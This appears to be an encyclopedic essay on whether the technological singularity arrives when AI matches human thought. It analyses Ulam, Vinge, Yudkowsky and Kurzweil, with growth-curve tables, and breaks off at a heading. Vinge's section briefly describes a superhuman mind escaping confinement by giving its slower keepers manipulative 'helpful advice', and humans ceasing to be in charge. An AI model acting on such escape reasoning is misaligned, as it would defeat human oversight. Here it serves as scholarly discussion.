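# Whether the technological singularity is reached when human thought no longer outpaces artificial intelligence

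## What the question asks and what "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for past human experience to apply. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, but they disagree on what it is and therefore on how anyone would recognise it. Some people in the industry say it has already begun, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, according to ABC News in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

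Under the parity criterion, the singularity comes when human thought no longer outpaces artificial intelligence. The nearest published wording is in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Its entry *Singularity* gives the general sense as a point where innovation radically transforms society, then narrows it to "the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence". The parity criterion is weaker because it requires only a tie. A sentence from a 2011 issue of the *New Yorker*, also quoted in the dictionary, is closer on this point because it places the singularity when AI is "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind".

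If human thought "no longer outpaces" artificial intelligence, that means only that it has lost its lead. AI may then pull ahead, stay level or fall back. "Singularity" is a much stronger term. Singularity Weblog's listed meanings include a place where a mathematical function has no derivative and a region of spacetime where gravity crushes matter to infinite density. In both cases the ordinary description stops working. Getting from a lost lead to a break of that kind requires at least two premises that the parity criterion does not contain: that machines continue past the human level, and that this changes the pace of events or makes the future unpredictable.

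### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The first recorded use of "singularity" for technological change concerned accelerating progress rather than a race between minds. It appears in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam of his friend, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

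Ulam's sentence about the singularity mentions only technology and ways of life, and it follows a remark by von Neumann about whether future generations would still care about abstract science. Ulam could have linked the singularity to thinking machines, since the same memorial describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in how the nervous system works.

Ulam's remark is also weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, because it paraphrases an undated conversation in one sentence, without a supporting argument. Ulam (1957) told J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written his first draft in haste and had not yet corrected it. It would be rash to infer much from the word "essential", even though "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly.

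According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already applied the mathematical idea to human affairs. He wrote of "singular points", both physical and moral, at which an imperceptible deviation decides the outcome and prediction becomes impossible.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, connected the singularity to machine minds. His 1983 article in the magazine *Omni* is the earliest citation for the term in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge later read Ulam's memorial, and in a 2001 interview that the dictionary reproduces, he said that he and von Neumann both had the idea of an unknowable future, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human. Almost from the start, therefore, people have used the word with two causes in mind, acceleration in general and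 the arrival of greater minds.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Human-level AI is a system that does about as well as people across the range of intellectual tasks. Journalists and companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes a system with human-level reasoning in any discipline, not just the few its makers trained it for. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else falls well short of this definition.

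Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual tasks. Dictionaries define it more loosely. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* includes an entity that surpasses people in overall intelligence "or in some particular measure of intelligence", so a chess program would qualify. Under the stricter definition, superintelligence is far beyond human-level AI, which only has to match people in general.

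AI might cross that gap through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by this process. People disagree about how much of the work machines must do for it to count as recursive self-improvement. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, a *Business Standard* article of July 2026, reserves the term for a machine that improves its own successor with no human directing the work, and argues that this definition sets a threshold that can be checked. The looser definition sets no threshold, because machines can do a growing share of the work for years while people still choose the goals.

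The parity criterion places the singularity at human-level AI, a lower bar than most people who write about it would set. Shivam treats AGI as a milestone on the way to it. In *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*, a reply to Altman, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney require that the system repeatedly improve itself and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. Parity alone meets neither condition. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) sets the bar higher still in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis he argues against is that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

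### Three claims under one word

Much of the confusion comes from writers who mean different things by "singularity" but cite one another as allies. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

He called one school accelerating change and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

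Vinge represents the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form of the claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, since predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, requires playing chess at its level.

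The intelligence explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines. Its core claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to ten in all, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process would die out. If the average were 1.1, the total would grow without limit.

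Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that nothing after that arrival can be predicted, and the strong explosion claim, that a much faster trend would replace the old one.

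Any one of the three could hold while the other two fail. Suppose chips, gene sequencing and solar panels improve at a compounding rate for another century and no machine ever matches a person at general reasoning. Change would have accelerated, but there would be no greater-than-human mind to make the future unpredictable or to design its own successor.

Or suppose that engineers build one superhuman mind after decades of slow, steady progress, and that neither they nor the machine can work out how to build a better one. People cannot foresee what it will do, but progress has not accelerated and AI has not begun to build better AI.

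An example of an intelligence explosion alone would be a world where technology advances slowly for two centuries until a single AI system begins to redesign itself and surpasses every human mind within a month, with no smooth curve leading up to the change. People might still foresee the outcome in outline, much as a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can safely bet on it against an amateur. That would refute the strong event horizon claim, that nothing is predictable. But this example is less clear-cut than the others because a runaway superintelligence would very probably make the future strange, which is all that the core event horizon claim requires.

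Engineers might reach human-level AI by slow, even steps and then get no further. This is the awkward case for the parity criterion, because human thought would no longer outpace AI, but all three strong claims would be false, as would the core claims about acceleration and feedback.

Yudkowsky criticized an older definition of this type, which identified the singularity with the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that an interesting point in history apart from its definition, and argued that a thesis needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". The same objection applies to defining the singularity as the moment when AI matches human thought, because the definition gives no reason to expect anything remarkable to follow.

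Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including a shift to a new form of social organisation and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. He found that most fell into three main groups, nearly the same as Yudkowsky's. He listed the emergence of superintelligence separately from the intelligence explosion, which is useful here because it allows for a greater mind that arrives without a runaway process. He also noted confusion over whether the singularity is an event or a long process, and the parity criterion treats it as an event with a date.

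### Three shapes of growth

What happens after machines match human thought depends on the shape of their growth curve. Suppose one number can measure machine capability, human thought stays fixed at 1, and machines start at 0.1. In the table, linear growth adds 0.1 every year, and exponential growth multiplies the level by ten every nine years. The last column follows the formula 1/(10 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed.

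| Year (t) | Linear | Exponential | 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.29 | no value |
| 18 | 1.9 | 10 | no value |

All three curves reach the human level in year 9, so the parity criterion gives the same date for each. A year later, machines on the linear curve are a tenth better than a person, and those on the exponential curve are not much further ahead. Machines on the third curve reach ten times the human level within eleven months of parity and a hundred times about a month after that. The formula for this curve divides by zero at t = 10, so the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at year 10 and never touches it. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

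Early progress is a poor guide to which curve a machine is on. In year 8, a year before the tie, the linear machine is at 0.9 of the human level, while the one about to begin runaway growth is at only 0.5.

The three paths differ in their doubling times. On the linear path, the first doubling takes one year, the next two, and the one after that four. On the exponential path, every doubling takes about 2.7 years, both before and after the tie, so no year stands out. With 1/(10 − t), the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

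An article in the South China Morning Post describes the singularity in this way. AI's speed doubles two years after it reaches the human level, then again after one year, six months, three months and six weeks. Those five intervals add up to about 3.9 years, and the total never reaches four, however many more are added. The article starts from Moore's law, the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, but a constant interval gives only exponential growth. The vertical line comes from the added assumption that each doubling in speed halves the wait for the next.

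Sandberg found few if any defenders of the idea that a singularity means a real quantity becoming infinite, and he regretted that the word's mathematical overtones had led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also described a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate past a constant human level. People notice differences between minds near their own level more than differences between minds well below it. A steadily improving machine would therefore seem to make no progress for years and then seem to leap ahead as it passed through the narrow human range.

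## Vinge's claim that greater-than-human minds end the human era

Vernor Vinge placed the singularity just past that narrow human range, at the arrival of the first mind greater than any person's. He started from a problem for science-fiction writers. In his 1983 *Omni* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and wrote that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the article his first in-print "fling at the Singularity".

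He made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge described four routes to a greater-than-human mind:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
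- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes to greater-than-human intelligence as a reason for confidence that one would succeed. But all except the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, three of the four would probably fail together.

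Vinge based his forecast largely on decades of steady improvement in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a date range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

When hardware would match the brain depended on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed enormously about that. Vinge reports the range of opinion at a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles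 every two years from 1992, a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years, until 2012, and a ten-billionfold gain takes about 66, until 2058. Vinge's window therefore depends on the brain not being near the top of that range. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, which would delay self-aware machines until hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

He next claimed that a greater mind would make progress much faster, including in creating still greater minds. He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each design in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

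The analogy makes a large change plausible. But human thought was a new method of solving problems, and a faster machine might only speed up that method.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate on an email list followed. In that debate, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disagreed about whether faster thinking brings faster progress. Hanson observed that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, while computer processors had sped up greatly over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that perhaps they would affect progress only above some threshold. Finney could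 be right, but then there is no simple link between speed and progress to make the runaway look inevitable.

Vinge finally argued that competition makes the singularity unavoidable if it is possible at all. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds as reasons it might not be possible. If it is possible, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it.

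That last claim is stronger than his reasoning supports. Competition explains why one country's ban would fail, but governments that all feared the same outcome would also have a reason to agree on limits and enforce them. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states racing to build military superintelligence and taking ever greater risks in the final hours. He thought this might be "a real extinction event", which would give both sides a strong motive to stop.

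When Vinge wrote that the human era would end, he meant that people would no longer be the most capable minds on Earth or the ones in charge. He considered human extinction possible, but not a necessary part of that change. Good had imagined a superhuman machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

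### A faster mind and a better mind

Vinge argued that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine, and in doing so he distinguished two forms of superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoners would feel like about 32 seconds to their masters.

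Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster than a human one. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like more than 57,000 years.

Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. More speed gives more of the same kind of thinking, and some problems need a different kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, so he used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He clearly thought that a thousand years of such a dog's life would not add up to any human insight, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

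The example shows that speed cannot close every gap between minds, but it does not show that there is a gap above humans like the one between dogs and humans. People write down their results and build on them, so a thousand years of human thought has added up to a great deal. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

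A simulation of a particular person's brain, called an upload, falls between the two. In the email debate, Vinge said that a speeded-up upload would be only weakly superhuman and that its own mind would not become much greater. Even if it were immortal, it would stay within the limits of its original design. People outside would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity.

### Why parity comes too early

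In the 1993 paper, Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. A machine that matched human intelligence and then stopped improving would therefore not bring about his singularity. But he had little doubt that if people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they could build more intelligent beings shortly afterward, so human-level AI would come just before the singularity.

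In later years, Vinge still required more than parity with humans. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, identified the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, required creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that is merely fast might not meet that requirement.

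The word "shortly" is important for the parity criterion, because if superhuman minds follow parity within months, the date of parity is a good approximation to the date of the singularity. How soon they follow depends on the form of superhumanity. Once a machine matches a person, engineers can probably make a weakly superhuman one by running it on faster hardware. If hardware speed doubles every two years, it would think at twice human speed two years after parity. A strongly superhuman machine would need a better design, and matching people doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to produce one.

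The philosopher Max More raised this objection in 1998, when he found human-level AI fairly plausible but the leap to superintelligence much more doubtful. Vinge replied that most people he had met doubted that machines would ever match humans but readily accepted that superintelligence would follow if they did. His reply describes other people's views and does not answer More's doubt.

Vinge also expected human-level machines to remain common after the singularity, in fairly humble roles. They might run embedded devices or serve as components in the lower functions of greater minds, and some might do nothing but process signals.

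### Enhanced humans need not fall behind

Under the parity criterion, the singularity is the outcome of a contest between people and machines. Vinge also allowed that people and machines could reach it together. He used "intelligence amplification" to mean any improvement in human thought from better access to information, better communication or a closer connection with computers. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

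Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be an easier road to superhumanity than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain. His list of projects, which appears in full in The Decoder's reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), includes chess teams that combine a person with a program, and software that helps groups think better than their members. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. He also considered direct connections to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but would require knowledge of the fine structure of vision and extremely precise placement of electrodes.

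If the greater-than-human mind were a person with machine help, the singularity could happen while human thought still outpaced AI, because no independent machine need ever have matched an unaided human brain. Parity is therefore not necessary for Vinge's singularity. It is not sufficient either, since a machine could match people and improve no further. Defenders of the parity criterion could reply that "human thought" means unaided thought. Unaided people would fall behind in this case, but they would fall behind people with machine help, whereas the criterion compares human thought with AI.

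Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors and be kind to those who chose to stay unaltered. He had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded that it was not. One reviewer warned him that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

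If groups of people with good tools can count as superhuman, the singularity may already have happened. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version of it happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan developed the idea in the debate conducted by Finney and colleagues. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on far more information processing than any individual could do. Sullivan's argument is a problem for any definition based only on superhuman results. Vinge can avoid it by requiring a single mind greater than a person's, but if a network wakes up "along with its users", it is hard to say where one mind ends and another begins.

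### The opaque wall

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future quite soon. At the singularity, he said, "our models must be discarded". He went further in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, calling things beyond that point "completely unknowable". In the 2007 talk, he said that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

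Most of the criticism in Hanson's collection targeted this claim. Finney challenged the comparison with lower animals. Insects do not understand people, but they hardly understand anything, and an insect's built-in model of the world often works well for dealing with humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, and its caution is justified because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. People might likewise draw simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds without being able to follow their thoughts.

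Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might lead to conclusions of that kind. If many superhuman beings copy themselves with variations and compete for limited resources, the types that leave the most copies will become the most common, whatever they think about. Economics supports similar forecasts, for example that beings with different resources and abilities will gain by trading. These predictions require several competitors, so they would be little help in forecasting a world controlled by one superintelligence with no rivals and no need to reproduce.

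The laws of physics would also still hold after the singularity. If current theory is right, no mind, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light. Vinge recalled having suggested that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. He accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

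Hanson objected that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, a goldfish is a poor comparison because, unlike people, it cannot reason about minds in the abstract. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. He offered a milder claim, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, but said his intuition still favoured the stronger one.

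Vinge had even come to find a more ordinary kind of superhuman plausible. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's but would sit at the top of a vast organisation of unconscious processes, and from outside it would look like a human with extraordinary intuition. He still thought people could not see beyond the singularity. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he held this view more strongly than most people, and he again compared people to goldfish.

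Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. That is a fair criticism of the milder claim, which fits a century of gradual change as well as a sudden break. Only the strong claim would require people to discard their models, and Vinge supported it by analogy and intuition. He also did not act as if he fully believed it, since he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and said that this would be a matter of life and death if the transition came slowly.

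### Whether the wall is in the world or in the observer

Vinge's argument depends on a gap between the mind making a prediction and the minds it is trying to predict, so the unpredictability he describes is relative to the observer. His argument does not depend on Maxwell's "singular points", where the outcome is hard for any mind to predict.

In his exchange with Finney and colleagues, Vinge largely accepted this. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity as more like a horizon, which moves back as the traveller advances. Michael Lorrey, another participant, had argued that for this reason nobody would ever reach the singularity, and that modern society already lies beyond the horizon of some people alive today.

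Vinge still preferred the word "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things. If minds can also merge, copy themselves and change size, there may be no one who remains the same person and sees the horizon move back.

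Such a wall has no single date, because unaided people would meet it first, enhanced people later, and each generation of superhuman minds might face another one created by its own successors. It also does not support the parity criterion, since at parity there is no gap in ability. A person should be able to predict a human-level machine roughly as well as they can predict another person, unless the machine thinks in a very foreign way.

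### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge allowed that the singularity might not happen, and described what that would look like. In 1993 he expected that if the brain was far more powerful than most experts believed, or if Penrose or Searle was right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful hardware, but none of it would ever wake up. This might look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

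By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. He ranked the failure to manage complexity as the second most likely future, behind a very sudden rise of superhuman intelligence in finely distributed computer systems. He called the obstacle "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would therefore add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would give only linear growth in results. Vinge did not assert that the rule was true, and he never defined "effectiveness" in a measurable way.

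Vinge also proposed two signs that the singularity was coming. The first was programmers turning from deterministic software engineering to non-deterministic methods closer to biology. The singularity would then probably be on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He would bet on failure if programmers kept to deterministic engineering. The second sign was persistent technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors.

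Vinge (2005) still planned around hardware, basing three of the four scenarios in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* on the future of Moore's law. In the 2007 talk, he described an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly, so customers stop buying advanced hardware that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers then slow their improvements, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research in materials science, which relies on new computers, also stagnates. By 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity went. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

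As of October 2026, most of these signs of failure are absent. Single-processor clock speeds did stop climbing in the mid-2000s, roughly when Vinge had said a levelling-off might begin. But the main reason was heat, and chip makers kept raising total performance by running many processors in parallel. Demand for advanced hardware is growing strongly, mostly because of AI. The change in software most closely matches his forecast. Developers train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and the same request can produce different answers. Persistent mass unemployment, one of his signs that the singularity is approaching, has not appeared.

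His dates are more doubtful. The thirty years given in the 1993 abstract ended in March 2023 without a mind that surpassed people in all areas, although Vinge predicted only the means to create one. The end of his range, 2030, is about four years away. The absence of the signs of failure is evidence against one scenario, in which software stops improving and hardware then does too. It does not rule out machines that reach the human level and stay there, because hardware could keep selling and improving then too.

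## Kurzweil's claim that accelerating technology leads to a singularity in 2045

Ray Kurzweil's argument runs in the opposite order to that of Vinge, who inferred that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. Kurzweil believes progress has been speeding up since life began, and he extended that trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence and a singularity in 2045. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly.

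### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve at least exponentially. He attributed this to two feedback loops. First, each stage of progress supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Second, a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises its growth rate. He combined the two loops in an equation for double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

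Kurzweil's best evidence is the falling price of computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend is older than Moore's law and spans five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

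The plot is good evidence that computing became cheaper at a rising rate for most of a century, regardless of the type of hardware. It is much weaker evidence for a law about all technology and evolution, and it does not measure intelligence.

Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress, the 1980s count as five, the 1970s as two and a half, and the whole twentieth century as about 20. The next ten decades count as 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240, which adds up to 20,460. But nobody has a unit for overall progress, so the total only restates the assumed doubling.

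Kurzweil adds that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes this as a series of doublings that continues in the same way, and objects that the reasoning then quickly becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would indeed add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Intervals that shrink this slowly add up without limit, so progress doesn't become infinite at any date. Bess's objection therefore holds against Kurzweil's loose illustration but not against the law.

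### The plot of milestones

For the time before computers, Kurzweil relies on a plot of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web.

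Anyone can produce a trend by choosing events to fit it. To meet this objection, Kurzweil made a second plot from fifteen lists of key events, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This plot shows the same trend with more scatter.

The lists are not all independent. Two come from the physicist Theodore Modis, who also merged similar and related events from the lists into 28 "canonical milestones" for a third plot. More importantly, the lists were all made around the same time, and people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

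Kurzweil's list shows how the choice of events can create a trend. His milestones include mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and modern *Homo sapiens*. Each group belongs to the one before it and is therefore younger, so the gaps tend to shrink as the list approaches modern humans. A list from mammals to the modern horse would probably show a similar pattern. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since more new technology appeared in the twentieth century than in any century of the Stone Age. But the slope of the line depends too much on the choice of events to support a forecast.

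### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

The date comes from a separate calculation about hardware, which starts with the computing power of one brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina's image-processing layer. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. Simulations of human hearing and of part of the cerebellum gave estimates of about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, to be cautious. Rounding the population to ten billion gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains combined.

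AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the remaining steps. Kurzweil expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Purchases of $1,000 per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
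| New computing capacity per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all living human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines produced that year relative to brains | equal | a billion times greater |

The growth rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Kurzweil allows roughly thirteen years to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, which takes about thirty doublings. Computing per dollar would have to double about every five months, but in 2005 he put the actual doubling time at about a year. He relies on the second feedback loop for the extra speed. At one doubling a year, the same gain would take about thirty years, moving the date to the early 2060s.

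Kurzweil argued that even if the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he estimated, the singularity would come only about eight years later. He is right that exponential growth makes the date insensitive to errors in the starting figures, but the date remains very sensitive to the doubling time.

### Why parity is only the precursor

On these figures, the computers produced in one year in the early 2030s would match the computing power of all living human brains. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be more powerful even then, because machines share knowledge quickly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. This would meet the parity criterion for humanity as a whole, but he explicitly denies that it is the singularity, because matching human intelligence does not yet profoundly expand it.

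Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, predicts that within 25 years machines will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence and then far surpass it. Asked whether a single machine matching a single person would be the singularity, he replies: "No, that's just the precursor." He expects machines with access to their own designs to then improve themselves in faster and faster cycles. The singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress.

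Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) also places the singularity after AI surpasses human intelligence. According to its jacket, AI will exceed human levels of intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s, and the singularity will follow by 2045. On this timetable, unaided human thought will have been behind AI for about fifteen years when the singularity arrives.

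Defenders of the parity criterion could still find some support in Kurzweil. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to how matter, living things or machines store and process information. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity would begin with the fifth epoch, the merger of technology with human intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that a machine would bring humanity into that epoch by passing the Turing test, which requires it to converse in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He expects this in 2029. Together, the two passages imply that the singularity begins at parity, but Kurzweil does not draw that conclusion and keeps the date at 2045.

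Even if equality with humans is too early a threshold, AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for waiting until machines are a billion times ahead. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. At the growth rate his dates imply, a threshold of a thousand would move the singularity from 2045 to about 2036, and a threshold of a million would move it to about 2041.

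AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the brains of everyone alive at one time with only the computers produced in one year. It considers this a minor gap because hardware lasts only a few years, and fast growth makes the gap smaller still. If output doubles every year, all the computers ever made have only about twice the capacity of the latest year's production.

His other test, that unenhanced people cannot follow technical progress, may give a different date. No scientist today can follow all of science. People could lose track of technology long before machines were a billion times ahead, or still understand it in general terms long afterwards.

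### The merger of humans and machines

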